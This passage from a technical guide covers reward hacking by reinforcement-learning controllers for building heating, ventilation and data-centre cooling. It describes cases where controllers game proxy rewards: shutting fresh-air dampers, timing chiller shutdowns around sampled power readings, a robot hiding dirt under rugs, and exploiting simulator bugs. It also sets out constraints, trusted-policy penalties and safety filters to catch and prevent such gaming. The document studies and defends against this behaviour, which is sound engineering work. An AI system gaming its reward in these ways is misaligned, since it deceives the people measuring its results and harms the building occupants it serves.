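This example uses the invented meeting room again, with ten people inside and 0 °C outside. The policy holds the room at 20 °C while it gradually learns during training to close the damper. The table shows four saved copies of the policy.

| Fresh air (litres a second) | Proxy score per hour | Carbon dioxide once it settles (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.4 | 920 |
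| 75 | −5.8 | 1,090 |
| 50 | −5.2 | 1,420 |
| 25 | −4.6 | 2,420 |

Each step improves the proxy by 0.6, but carbon dioxide rises by 170, then 330, then 1,000 ppm. An engineer who extrapolated in a straight line from the first two copies would expect about 1,420 ppm at the lowest flow, which is 1,000 ppm too low. The plot therefore has to cover all of training. Going back to a copy from before the air got stale is a temporary fix, since further training on the same formula will close the damper again.

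Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the founding experiment of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations with known true rewards: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to a pandemic, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulations. Four had the right terms but the wrong weights, four used a different measure of the goal, such as average speed instead of journey time, and one measured speed only near a motorway merge.

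They then trained policies of varying capability on each proxy, mostly by changing the size of the neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As further checks, they varied the length of training in the Atari game, the precision of the cars' acceleration, and the amount of random testing that supplied the pandemic policy's data on how many people were infected.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. This happened with only one of the four proxies that had wrong weights, but with four of the other five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are weak evidence that a missing or substituted term deserves attention before the exact value of a weight. The count also seems to depend on network size. One Atari proxy is not among the five, yet the true reward fell when Pan and colleagues trained on it for longer.

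In four of the five cases, the fall came suddenly at a particular network size, where the policy's behaviour also changed. On the motorway, small networks let the self-driving car merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political cost of restricting people who could see little sign of infection.

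The diabetes case got worse gradually. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might reasonably prefer this treatment, and it counts as hacking only because Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as cost.

An engineer can see a gradual decline like the one in the meeting room on a plot before it becomes serious, but may not see a sudden one in time. A test result therefore applies only to the network, sensors and actuators tested. When Pan and colleagues let the cars choose their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Replacing a building's three-position damper with a continuous one is a comparable change and calls for a new test, even if the reward formula stays the same.

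A controller can hack its reward even when the proxy and true rewards correlate well. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs for each policy, early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation weakened with training but remained positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred.

### Comparison with a trusted controller

The engineer compares the learned policy with the building's existing control rules by running both under the same weather and occupancy, then comparing the proxy reward and every recorded measure. If the policy scores better on the proxy but clearly worse on one of the measures, someone has to explain why.

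Splitting the saving by equipment also helps. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reported a 22% improvement over the built-in controller for a data centre simulated in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulation program, but a single figure like this doesn't show where a saving arises. In the meeting room, shutting the damper cuts power by 38%, and a breakdown would attribute all of it to fresh air that the system no longer heats, a saving that better control could not produce.

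Pan and colleagues tried to automate the comparison. Their detectors had to separate acceptable policies from problematic ones without access to the true reward, using one trusted policy as a reference. A detector calculates how differently the trusted policy would act in each situation that the unknown policy reaches. It then scores the unknown policy by the average or range of these differences.

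Each detector was judged by the chance that it scores a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, which is 50% for random guessing. Across five tasks, the three detectors' results ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the pandemic task, the range-based detector got 88%, while the two that used averages got 45% and 60%. This may be because the policies differed from the trusted one at only a few decisive moments, which an average would hide. The evidence is thin, because that task had only 13 policies, six of them problematic, which gives 42 pairs to compare.

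These detectors measure how differently a controller behaves, not whether it does harm. A controller that saves energy has to act differently from the old rules, so a high score in a building is only a reason to look more closely. Pan and colleagues also warn that if designers add a detector to the training objective, training will optimise the policy against it.

Later work has mostly focused on definitions and training methods, including the theorem by Skalse and colleagues and the correlation-based definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations, and proposes algorithms that ask the user what they meant. In a building, facility managers could answer these questions.

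### Loophole or simulator fault

Some of Pan and colleagues' Atari policies exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game went on. The proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting little, so a plane that never moved scored well. Here the simulator needs to be fixed, whereas the stopped car on the ramp needs a new reward formula.

A second simulator with independently written physics helps to distinguish a flawed reward formula from a flawed simulator. The engineer can replay the recorded commands in it to test whether the two simulators predict the same temperatures and power. The engineer can also run the policy itself there, responding to the new conditions, to test whether it still scores well. If the proxy reward stays high and the neglected measure stays bad, the reward formula is at fault. If the proxy reward drops, the policy earned reward in the first simulator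 from something that the second does not reproduce, and measurements from real equipment are needed to determine which simulator is right.

An earlier clue is that energy use, temperature and air quality all improve together in the recorded measures. The policy may simply be good, but the engineer should check the simulator's physics before trusting the result. For example, shutting the meeting-room damper saves 2.4 kW in any simulator that accounts for heating fresh air, but it makes the air stale. If the simulator counts that heat only when the damper has been open for a full 15-minute interval, a policy can briefly shut the damper once in every interval and get nearly all the fresh air with no heating energy counted for it.

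### The data centre where the coldest setpoint always won

In February 2023, a user of SINERGYM, which runs on EnergyPlus, posted a question on Unmet Hours, a question-and-answer site for people who model building energy. The post, *2ZoneDataCenterHVAC_wEconomizer Power optimization always at lower setpoint* (2023), reports that always choosing the lowest possible cooling setpoint saved the most energy in a simulated data centre. The servers then used much less power, while the cooling system used only a little more. The user asked whether the EnergyPlus model was flawed. The site still listed the question as unanswered in 2024.

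The behaviour follows from how the program calculates server power. According to EnergyPlus' *Zone Internal Gains*, it multiplies the processors' design power by a curve that depends on their workload and the temperature of the air entering the server. A similar curve sets the airflow through the server, which determines fan power. Both effects have a physical basis, since warm chips leak more current and server fans speed up in warm air. But whoever builds the model supplies the curves, and so sets the size of the effects. In *IT Equipment*, another user of the site asked which publications the formula came from.

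Changing one input can reverse the result. An example in the EnergyPlus documentation has 200 servers of 500 W each, 100 kW in total, with fans using 40% of the power when the incoming air is at 15 °C. Suppose that airflow rises by 2% for each extra degree and that fan power is proportional to the cube of airflow, so it rises by about 6%. Suppose also that the cooling plant uses 1 kW to remove 4 kW of heat at 15 °C, and 3% less power for each degree warmer.

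Raising the air temperature from 15 to 16 °C then adds 2.45 kW to the servers' power use and saves 0.16 kW of cooling, so the total rises by 2.3 kW and the colder setpoint uses less power. If the fans use only 5% of server power, the same change adds 0.3 kW to the servers' power use and saves 0.7 kW of cooling, so the warmer setpoint uses less. The two effects balance when the fans use about 10% of server power.

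To check whether the cold setpoint reflects real physics, an engineer would first work out how much of the saving comes from colder air. EnergyPlus can report what the processors and fans would have used if the incoming air had stayed at its design temperature. Subtracting their actual use from these figures gives the saving from colder air for each.

The decisive test is to keep the workload on one rack of real servers constant, lower the air temperature a degree at a time and record the power. If the power keeps falling as the curve predicts, the saving is real and the cold setpoint is correct, at least for energy. If the power levels off, for example because the fans have reached their minimum speed, the model has extended the curve beyond the range where it holds, and the policy is exploiting the error.

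The cooling model needs checking too, because it would favour the same setpoint if it understated the power needed to produce very cold air or let the plant deliver more cooling than the real plant can. The engineer should also confirm that the setpoint does what its name suggests, because in one airflow mode EnergyPlus ignores the zone's cooling setpoint and controls the supply air instead. That is unlikely to explain the user's result, since the setpoint clearly had an effect there.

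A second simulator may not help in this case, because agreement between simulators is evidence only if they don't share the assumption in question. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025) and *A Configurable Pythonic Data Center Model for Sustainable Cooling and ML Integration* (2024) also make processor power depend on the temperature of the incoming air. The latter uses linear equations, which never level off, so a policy could earn the same doubtful saving there.

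The same data centre also has a true reward loophole if the reward counts only the cooling system's power, as the formula used by Manjavacas and colleagues does. In the example with 40% fan power, moving from 15 to 16 °C improves the score because cooling power falls by 0.16 kW, but total power rises by 2.3 kW. An accurate simulator would reproduce this loophole, and only a reward that also counts the servers' power would remove it.

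### Why successful training does not validate a simulator

A faulty simulator often doesn't make training fail. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) worked with Acrobot, a standard exercise in which a controller swings up a two-link pendulum. To speed up learning, they added a bonus for bringing the pendulum's energy close to a target, calculating the energy with a formula they had recovered from simulated motion. They then recovered the formula again from simulations with the wrong mass.

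One number summarises each learning curve, with higher values meaning faster learning. Training scored −147.8 without the bonus and −91.3 with the correct one. With mass errors of 10, 30 and 100%, it scored −90.8, −88.6 and −90.8, so even doubling the mass made no visible difference. At 300% the score dropped to −100.5, still far better than with no bonus.

However, the errors were in the bonus formula, and a bonus of this form can change how fast a policy learns but not which policy is best. A wrong insulation value in a building simulator does change the best policy, so the experiment is weaker evidence about buildings than it first seems. Still, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael sensibly conclude that training can absorb an error without any sign of it. The harm appears later, when the policy runs on hardware with the correct mass.

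They suggest checking the simulator directly by testing relations that its output must satisfy if the physics is right. For the pendulum, one such relation is that energy stays constant when nothing drives or brakes it. The method detected all 15 planted faults and identified the violated relation each time. With a little measurement noise, it detected 12. A simpler test ran the healthy and faulty simulators from identical starting conditions and compared the results. It found all 15 faults even with noise, but couldn't identify what was wrong.

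The equivalent relation in a building is the heat balance. In the invented room, 4.2 kW should hold a steady 21 °C when it is freezing outside. If the simulated room instead warms by 0.05 °C in a quarter of an hour, the simulation has added 0.8 kW of heat that has no source (4 kWh per degree × 0.05 °C ÷ 0.25 hours). An engineer can calculate this error at every step and compare its size under the learned policy and under the old rules. If it is much larger under the learned policy, the policy may be exploiting the fault. A team that trains on a model of a live plant can run these checks as unit tests.

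*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, describes a study by Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard. They built four EnergyPlus models of one test house, varying the insulation and air leakage so that heat loss rates differed by roughly 30% between models. They trained a controller on each model and tested it both in simulation and in the real house. All four controllers kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint, although they had learned different strategies. This result seems at first to contradict the concern about simulator errors.

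The two results are compatible because a controller with a thermometer can compensate for many of the simulator's errors. Suppose a policy trained in the R = 5 room supplies 4.2 kW at 21 °C and another 5 kW for each degree below that. In a leakier room with R = 4, the temperature settles at 20.8 °C, whereas a constant 4.2 kW would let it fall to 16.8 °C. But holding 20.8 °C takes 5.2 kW, 24% more than the simulator predicted, so the error appears mainly in energy use rather than temperature.

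Feedback helps less when a policy has to plan ahead. Kerr and Howard found that the real house stored more heat than their models assumed. The error did not harm temperature control, but the laboratory says accuracy may matter more for tasks such as buying energy when it is cheap or reducing demand on request. With the heating off and 0 °C outside, the invented room takes about an hour to cool from 21 to 20 °C. With twice the heat capacity it takes nearly two hours, so a policy trained on the lighter room would use only half of the time the heating could stay off. If the real room instead stored less heat than the model assumed, the policy would leave the heating off too long and people would get cold.

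Good temperature control in the real house is therefore no evidence that the simulator predicts energy correctly or that the policy is free of reward hacking. The kind of simulator error also matters. Kerr and Howard's models had the wrong amount of insulation, but heat still flowed from warm to cold in all of them. In the hotel simulator that Ali and colleagues abandoned, opening a chilled-water valve could heat a room. An error like that can let a policy earn reward from a physically impossible effect, and temperature feedback from the real building cannot correct a strategy that depends on it.

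### The worst hours

Yearly averages hide brief failures. If a data centre runs at 22 °C all year except for 40 hours at 35 °C, its yearly mean is 22.06 °C. The engineer should sort the simulated hours by each recorded measure and read the full records of the worst twenty or so, including sensor values and commands. The total number of hot hours also doesn't show whether they fell in one weekend or were spread over a summer, which may be different problems.

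Buildings respond slowly, so the cause of a bad hour often comes well before it. A room may be cold at 9 am because the policy let it cool at midnight, so the printout needs to start the previous evening.

For data centres, EnergyPlus counts the hours when air entering the servers is outside the range for their equipment class, and reports how far outside it is. It does this separately for temperature, dew point and relative humidity. Testing the cold-setpoint policy requires all three, because air can be at a safe temperature for the servers and still be too humid. The worst hours are also a starting point for choosing alarm levels for operation.

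### A planted hack in a cooling controller

An engineer who reviews the worst hours still has to work out why the policy acted as it did. Many methods exist for explaining a policy's choices, for example by splitting its expected reward into terms or by showing what would have happened after a different action. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that would compare these methods by planting known faults in trained controllers.

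One of the planted faults is a reward hack in a simplified data centre. The cooling controller swings its setpoints up and down, which lowers the energy use that the reward measures at each instant but breaks temperature limits that apply over several steps. Such swings can raise the reward without saving the energy it appears to measure. In an invented example, the reward uses a reading of the chiller's power taken every fifteen minutes, and the policy can change the setpoint every five. The chiller runs at 15 kW for ten minutes and stops for the five minutes around each reading. Every reading is zero, while the electricity meter shows an average of 10 kW. Comparing the metered energy with the energy in the reward would expose this immediately.

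In the benchmark, the investigator is an AI coding agent built on a large language model. It gets the source code, the trained controller and one explanation method, and it may run experiments and retrain the controller. It does not have to name the fault. Its score is the share of lost performance that it restores. If a healthy controller achieves 100, the hacked one 40 and the repaired one 85, the agent has restored 45 of the 60 lost points and scores 0.75. To measure what the explanations add, the benchmark includes two control conditions, one in which the agent has no explanation method and one in which it gets a plain description of the fault.

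Rachum and colleagues had not run the pilot when they published their design, so nobody knows yet how often the agent would find the planted hack. Their scoring also needs care for this kind of fault, because the hacked controller may earn more proxy reward than the healthy one. Performance therefore has to be measured separately from the reward, as in an engineer's own test.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people find flaws in a trained agent. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. When non-experts saw altered game scenes that would have changed the agent's action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. But Rachum and colleagues expect at least one explanation method to lead to worse repairs than no explanation, by presenting a real symptom as the cause.

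## Training under constraints instead of penalties

Once a test has exposed a loophole, the engineer has to change the training, but adjusting the comfort weight w is often a poor remedy because the value at which a policy stops heating differs from building to building. Most owners will find it easier to say how much discomfort they accept, for example an average of half a degree below the comfort band, than to choose a weight.

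A constrained Markov decision process starts from a statement like that. The reward contains only energy use, and a second formula, the cost, scores the discomfort. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected return, and J_c is the same kind of sum for the cost. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of the limit. It can cap a discounted sum, cap an average over time, or require the total to stay under a cap with some minimum probability. All three apply to a whole run of operation. A limit that must hold at every time step is an instantaneous constraint and generally needs other methods.

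### How the multiplier finds the weight

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a penalty but adjusts the weight automatically. It trains the policy on

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

where the multiplier λ does the job of w. Training repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy for a while with λ held constant.
2. Estimate J_c from recent runs, or with a second neural network that predicts the cost.
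3. Add η(J_c − d) to λ, where η is a small step size. This raises λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it while there is slack.
4. Reset λ to zero if it has become negative, or to a ceiling λ_max if it has gone above that.

In the invented room with R = 5 °C per kilowatt and 0 °C outside, suppose the owner accepts an average shortfall of 0.5 °C below 20 °C. Training starts with λ = 0, so the best policy leaves the heating off and the shortfall is 20 °C. With η = 0.001, each update adds 0.001 × (20 − 0.5) = 0.0195 to λ. After eleven updates λ is 0.21, and a degree of shortfall loses more reward than the 0.2 kW it saves, so the best policy heats the room to 20 °C. The shortfall is then zero, which is 0.5 °C under the limit, so λ falls by 0.0005 per update until it drops below 0.2 and the heating goes off again.

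From then on λ stays close to 0.2, which is 1/R. In the leakier room with R = 3, the same procedure ends near 0.33 without anybody measuring the insulation. (Discounting raises both values, as it raised the original threshold.)

The policy does not settle in this example. It heats fully in 39 updates out of 40 and lets the room freeze in the other, which gives the required average of 0.5 °C over training. An engineer who stopped training at the wrong update would install the policy that lets the room freeze. Real training changes a policy more gradually, but oscillation is a known problem, and Liebeskind and colleagues mention variants of the method that damp it. The engineer should still test the saved copy that will go into the building, since its performance may be far from the average over training.

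λ approaches the constraint's shadow price, which is the energy that one more unit of permitted discomfort would save. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters that this price varies. Its experiments used the simulator from the 2026 Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller has to run buildings it was not trained on. The first experiments used a planner with a model of the building, so that only the treatment of comfort differed.

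The best fixed penalty weight scored 0.2% better than a hard comfort limit on 30 training scenarios, but 3.9% worse on 48 new buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A weight about a third as large scored 7.5% worse than the hard limit on the training scenarios and 379% worse on the new buildings, where the planner gave up comfort almost everywhere. An engineer who saw only the training results might have accepted the smaller weight.

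Automatic adjustment solves this only if each building gets its own training run. A single policy trained on many buildings has one multiplier for the whole group. Suppose half the rooms are well insulated (R = 5) and half are leaky (R = 3), and the constraint allows an average shortfall of 0.5 °C across all of them. Each degree-hour of shortfall saves 0.33 kWh in a leaky room and 0.2 kWh in a well-insulated one. If the policy can tell the rooms apart, it saves the most energy by keeping the well-insulated rooms at 20 °C and the leaky ones at 19 °C.

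### What an average permits

The same thing happens over time. An allowed average shortfall of 0.5 °C over 100 hours is 50 degree-hours. A policy can use this allowance by holding 19.5 °C throughout, or by holding 20 °C for 90 hours and 15 °C for the other ten. In the R = 5 room, the first pattern uses 100 × 3.9 = 390 kWh, and the second uses 90 × 4.0 + 10 × 3.0 = 390 kWh. Switching between the two temperatures does not change the total if the room starts and ends equally warm. Because the energy and the measured discomfort are identical, training does not favor the first pattern, which people would barely notice.

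With a heat pump, training would push the controller toward the worse pattern. For the pump in the earlier example, a degree-hour of shortfall saves 0.05 kWh on a mild day and 0.10 kWh on a freezing one, so the policy that uses the least energy uses up the whole allowance on the coldest days.

Squaring the shortfall reduces the problem. If the average squared shortfall is limited to 0.25, a steady 19.5 °C just meets the limit, while ten hours in every hundred at 15 °C produce ten times the limit. One hour in every hundred at 15 °C would still pass. The designer can also add a second constraint, with its own multiplier, on the share of hours spent more than a degree too cold.

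### When the limit is zero

Designers who dislike these averages can make the constraint impossible to meet by setting d to zero. Liebeskind and colleagues set d to zero in their simulated heat-pump house. Some of their runs start with the house already outside the comfort band, and no policy can bring it back at once, so the expected cost is always positive. The multiplier can then only rise, and it reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten training runs.

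The two constrained learners used 30% and 33% more energy than the same algorithms with a fixed weight of 2, and 11 to 13% more than the plain PI controller. They reduced discomfort by 11% and 43% relative to that fixed weight, but still left about 13 and 7 degree-hours over two weeks. One of them used almost the same energy as a learner trained with a fixed weight of 100, because the hand-picked ceiling on the multiplier was acting as the comfort weight. A small positive limit on discomfort would have let the multiplier settle, though Liebeskind and colleagues point out that this is a different requirement.

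The multiplier climbed in a similar way when Chen and colleagues trained policies in place of the planner, reaching 50 in one run and 61 in the other after three million training steps. Their limit was positive, but discomfort fell below it only when the simulated building was almost empty. The method still worked better than a fixed penalty on building and climate combinations kept out of training, with an average loss of 0.028 against 0.047. However, discomfort on those test cases rose again late in training, from 0.0006 to 0.0016, while it kept falling in the training scenarios, so a constraint on training data does not automatically carry over to another building.

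### Savings with a comfort constraint

Sanchez and Cai (2025), in *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, simulated an Indiana office where the electricity price varied by time of day. Ordinary learners, trained with a penalty for breaking comfort limits, either ran up high bills or broke the limits badly, depending on the penalty weight. A constrained learner cut the bill by up to 16.1% with few violations, about as much as a planner saved with a perfect model of the simulated building. Simple linear policies trained more steadily than neural networks, saved 4% more and broke the limits less.

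In *Efficient HVAC Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and EnergyPlus*, Markowitz and Drenkow used a constraint to avoid tuning the reward. They first trained a controller for a twelve-zone office with energy and temperature in one formula, and it saved 7.6% compared with EnergyPlus's built-in controller. They then moved the temperature term into a constraint on the total deviation from the thermostat settings, and the saving was 5.8%. The first figure depends on the weight in the original reward and the second on the constraint's limit, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much energy saving must be given up for comfort. The designer still has to choose the limit, but it has a physical meaning, so a building owner can say what it should be.

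Markowitz and Drenkow also had the built-in controller turn the HVAC system on and off, so the policy could not save energy by keeping the system off. This rule closes the crudest loophole regardless of what the constraint allows.

### Rewards that put limits in order

Another approach rewards energy savings only when the policy has met every hard limit. In the invented room, the reward could be 10 minus the power in kilowatts when the temperature is at least 20 °C, and the negative of the shortfall in degrees otherwise. Holding 20 °C then scores +6.0, and letting the room fall to 0 °C scores −20. In the leakier room, holding 20 °C still scores +3.3, so the designer doesn't have to find the right weight for either room.

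The bonus must be large enough. If it were 3 instead of 10, holding 20 °C in the R = 5 room would score −1.0 while holding 19.9 °C would score −0.1, so the best policy would stay just under the limit. The worst score possible while meeting every limit must be higher than the best score possible while breaking one, and an engineer can check this by hand.

Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, designed such a reward for a plant that cools nine buildings at an Australian university. The plant has three chillers of 1,700 kW and one of 710 kW. The policy sets the water flow through each chiller, using a forecast of cooling demand for the next 24 hours. The reward formula checks the limits in a fixed order and penalises only the first one the policy breaks.

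Two of the limits are hard constraints. The chillers together must supply the cooling that the buildings demand, and the water must return at between 6.56 and 14 °C. The team chose these two because they had proved the hardest to satisfy, rather than for the harm that breaking them would do. The policy can earn a positive reward only when it meets both. The other limits are weighted terms in the base reward, along with penalties for frequent switching and for running many chillers.

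Over two months, the controller used 66.49 MWh, 28% less than the 92.35 MWh used under the existing rules. A simpler learned controller without the forecast used about 74 MWh.

The average efficiency of the running chillers explains only part of this saving. It rose from 8.03 to 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, which would save about 9% of the electricity for the same amount of cooling. By that rough calculation, most of the remaining saving came from producing about a fifth less cooling. Musgrave and colleagues credit part of the saving to a closer match between supply and demand, so the old rules may have overcooled the buildings. But the policy works from forecast demand, and the forecast had a normalised average error of 0.235. If the forecast is too low, the controller can meet its hard limit while the rooms get warm. Room temperatures would show whether this happened,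 but the reward does not include them.

The policy also ran chillers below their minimum load, 20% of capacity, more often than the old rules did. This happened for short periods when the campus needed less than 300 kW. The small chiller can run within its limit at any load above 142 kW, so at least some of these violations look avoidable. Minimum load was one of the weighted terms, and a policy can trade these against energy use as it can in an ordinary reward.

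### A gridworld with a known gap

These building studies can't measure how far constraints close the gap between the proxy and the true objective, because nobody has written down the true objective in full. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) therefore uses a toy problem with a gap of known size. A robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin.

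Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted two points whenever the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, and its final sensor score was still 23.

The penalty targets the gap exactly. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so

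gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost

If a program ended the episode after K concealed or abandoned pieces, the number of deliveries could be at most K below the sensor gain in every episode, whereas a Lagrangian limit holds only on average. Osei proved this bound but did not train that version. The experiment used a constant multiplier, which makes it an ordinary penalty with a very well-chosen target.

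Besides the penalty, the second robot had longer training, 800 episodes compared with 500 for the first, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot drifted back towards delivering nothing even though the penalty was still there. The successful robot also ended its run holding a piece of dirt, which is one of the two behaviours the penalty was meant to stop, though it may have run out of time. The totals are also inconsistent. Both robots finished with the same sensor score on the same layout, but the paper lists a gain of 2 for one and 3 for the other. This doesn't affect the algebra, but the results all come from a single layout and are worth repeating.

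A building engineer can borrow the idea of setting a penalty equal to the gain from a loophole. If the penalty equals the heating energy saved by supplying the meeting room with less than 100 litres of fresh air a second, the controller gains nothing by shutting the damper. The engineer has to know about the damper in advance, as Osei knew about the rug.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a method that needs no list of loopholes. They penalise a policy for spending its time in situations that a trusted policy rarely meets, since a proxy is most likely to fail there. Write μ(s, a) for the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The method maximises

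proxy return − κ√χ², where χ² = Σ μ_new(s, a) × [μ_new(s, a)/μ_trusted(s, a) − 1]

The sum runs over all states and actions, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the old ventilation schedule shuts a damper during 5% of occupied hours, and a new policy differs only in how often it shuts the damper. Shutting it for 10% of those hours gives √χ² = 0.23, shutting it for half of them gives 2.1, and shutting it for all of them gives 4.4. If the old schedule never shut the damper with people in the room, the penalty is infinite for a new policy that does so for even one hour.

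Small changes in action can add up, so penalising unfamiliar actions alone, though simpler, may not be enough. If the controller supplies 10% less heat at every step, the invented room settles at 18.9 °C instead of 21 °C. In the diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time moved the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare the states that the two policies reach. They estimate the difference with a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' records apart.

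They tested the method on simulations including three from Pan and colleagues' work. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The last column gives the penalised policy's improvement over the trusted policy as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward | Improvement achieved |
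|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 | 11% |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 | 86% |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three cases, and the policies still improved on the trusted one. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only changed actions, the pandemic and diabetes policies did no better than the trusted policy. Even the first penalty kept training away from most of the possible improvement in the pandemic case, presumably because the best behaviour there was very different from the trusted policy's. A plant whose existing rules are far from optimal could lose most of its potential saving in the same way.

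These figures are somewhat better than a designer could expect in practice, because they use the value of κ that gave the highest true reward, which a designer cannot measure. The theory gives κ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy under the trusted policy and r is its correlation with the true reward, but calculating r also requires the true reward. A designer could estimate r by having facility managers rate a sample of ordinary operating hours.

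The theory also guarantees a minimum change in true reward only for policies that never enter a situation the trusted policy always avoids, and that minimum can be negative. Liu and colleagues note that a correlation measured under the trusted policy provides no information about such situations, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Their own method did better in the worst case in five test environments, but it has the same limitation.

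### Single moments and unwritten quantities

All of these methods act during training. The finished policy is fixed and does not check its commands against a limit. Su and colleagues group the Lagrangian method with ordinary penalties, as techniques that encourage a policy to respect a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. A heatwave or a broken fan can put the plant in conditions that the training average did not cover. If a server room must not exceed 27 °C, a separate component has to check commands while the plant is running.

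A constraint also does not protect quantities it leaves out. Under a temperature constraint, a policy can still shut the meeting-room damper, because the multiplier does not change when the air gets stale. An ordered reward would give the policy full credit for the energy saved.

Keeping the controller close to a trusted policy offers some protection here, because old rules often meet requirements that nobody wrote down. This works only if the recorded state distinguishes the situations in which the old policy acts differently. Suppose the old schedule shuts the damper every night, when the building is empty, but the state includes neither the hour nor the number of people. Shutting the damper at noon in a full meeting room can then look the same as the normal night-time closure, so the penalty for departing from the old schedule does little to discourage it.

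## Blocking actions that break physical limits

A safety filter sits between the policy and the equipment and replaces any command that would break a limit. It checks every command while the plant is running, so it works even if the policy was badly trained.

Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on future sensor readings. An action constraint limits the controller's commands, for example by keeping a chilled-water setpoint between 6 and 12 °C, and the filter can check each command before sending it. An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, such as the room temperature an hour from now, so the filter has to predict that reading. In power systems, Su and colleagues call bounds on actions straightforward to enforce and keeping the next state within limits the main challenge.

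| Method | Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees if its inputs are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | Clip the command to a fixed range and step size | The equipment's limits | Commands stay in range |
| Masking | Remove forbidden options before the policy chooses | A list of when each option is forbidden | The policy never picks a listed option |
| Projection | Send the permitted command nearest to the proposed one | A model that predicts readings | Predicted readings stay within limits |
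| Shield | Allow only actions after which the plant can always stay safe | A model with a finite list of states | The modelled plant never reaches an unsafe state |
| Control barrier function | Limit how fast the plant may approach a limit | A model of the next step | The plant stays within the limit while a permitted command exists |
| Predictive filter | Allow a command only if a safe plan can follow it | A model and forecasts for many steps | A safe plan exists at every step |

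### Ranges, rates and masks

If a policy outputs a chilled-water setpoint of 4 °C and the allowed range is 6 to 12 °C, clipping raises the setpoint to 6 °C. A rate limit similarly restricts the size of each change. With a limit of 0.5 °C per five-minute step, moving the setpoint from 12 to 7 °C takes 50 minutes. This protects the chiller from abrupt changes but delays cooling that the building may need urgently, so the limit may have to be looser for decreases.

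Masking suits controllers that choose from a list of actions. Suppose a policy gives a 50% probability to stopping the running chiller, 30% to changing nothing and 20% to starting a second chiller. The first chiller started five minutes ago and has to run for at least fifteen. The mask sets the probability of stopping it to zero and scales the other two probabilities up to 60% and 40%.

Separate ranges for each device can miss a harmful combination. In *Who Earns the Safety?*, Wang (2026) trained heating controllers partly on a neural network's predictions of energy use. A guard kept their commands close to combinations recorded in earlier operation. When Wang switched the guard off, one controller chose combinations absent from the network's training data, although each command was within its own range. Energy use in the building simulator was 2.6 million kWh, compared with about 590 kWh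 with the guard on. A small building could not use that much energy in a one-day test, so the controller had probably also pushed the simulator beyond the range where its physics holds.

### A minimum for fresh air

A fixed minimum for outdoor air closes the ventilation loophole. In the invented meeting room, 86 litres of fresh air a second keep ten people at 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. If the filter gives the damper either the policy's request or 86 litres a second, whichever is larger, the damper never shuts. A request to shut it then produces the same airflow, power use and score as a request for 86 litres, whatever the reward formula.

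The limit changes which other behaviours score best. Holding 20 °C with this airflow takes 6.1 kW and scores −6.1 an hour. At w = 0.25, switching the heating off still scores −5.0, so the best policy now supplies fresh air but lets people freeze. Without the limit, the best policy at that weight kept people warm but left the air stale. The weight above which heating scores better than switching it off rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so the engineer has to recheck the reward or limit the temperature as well.

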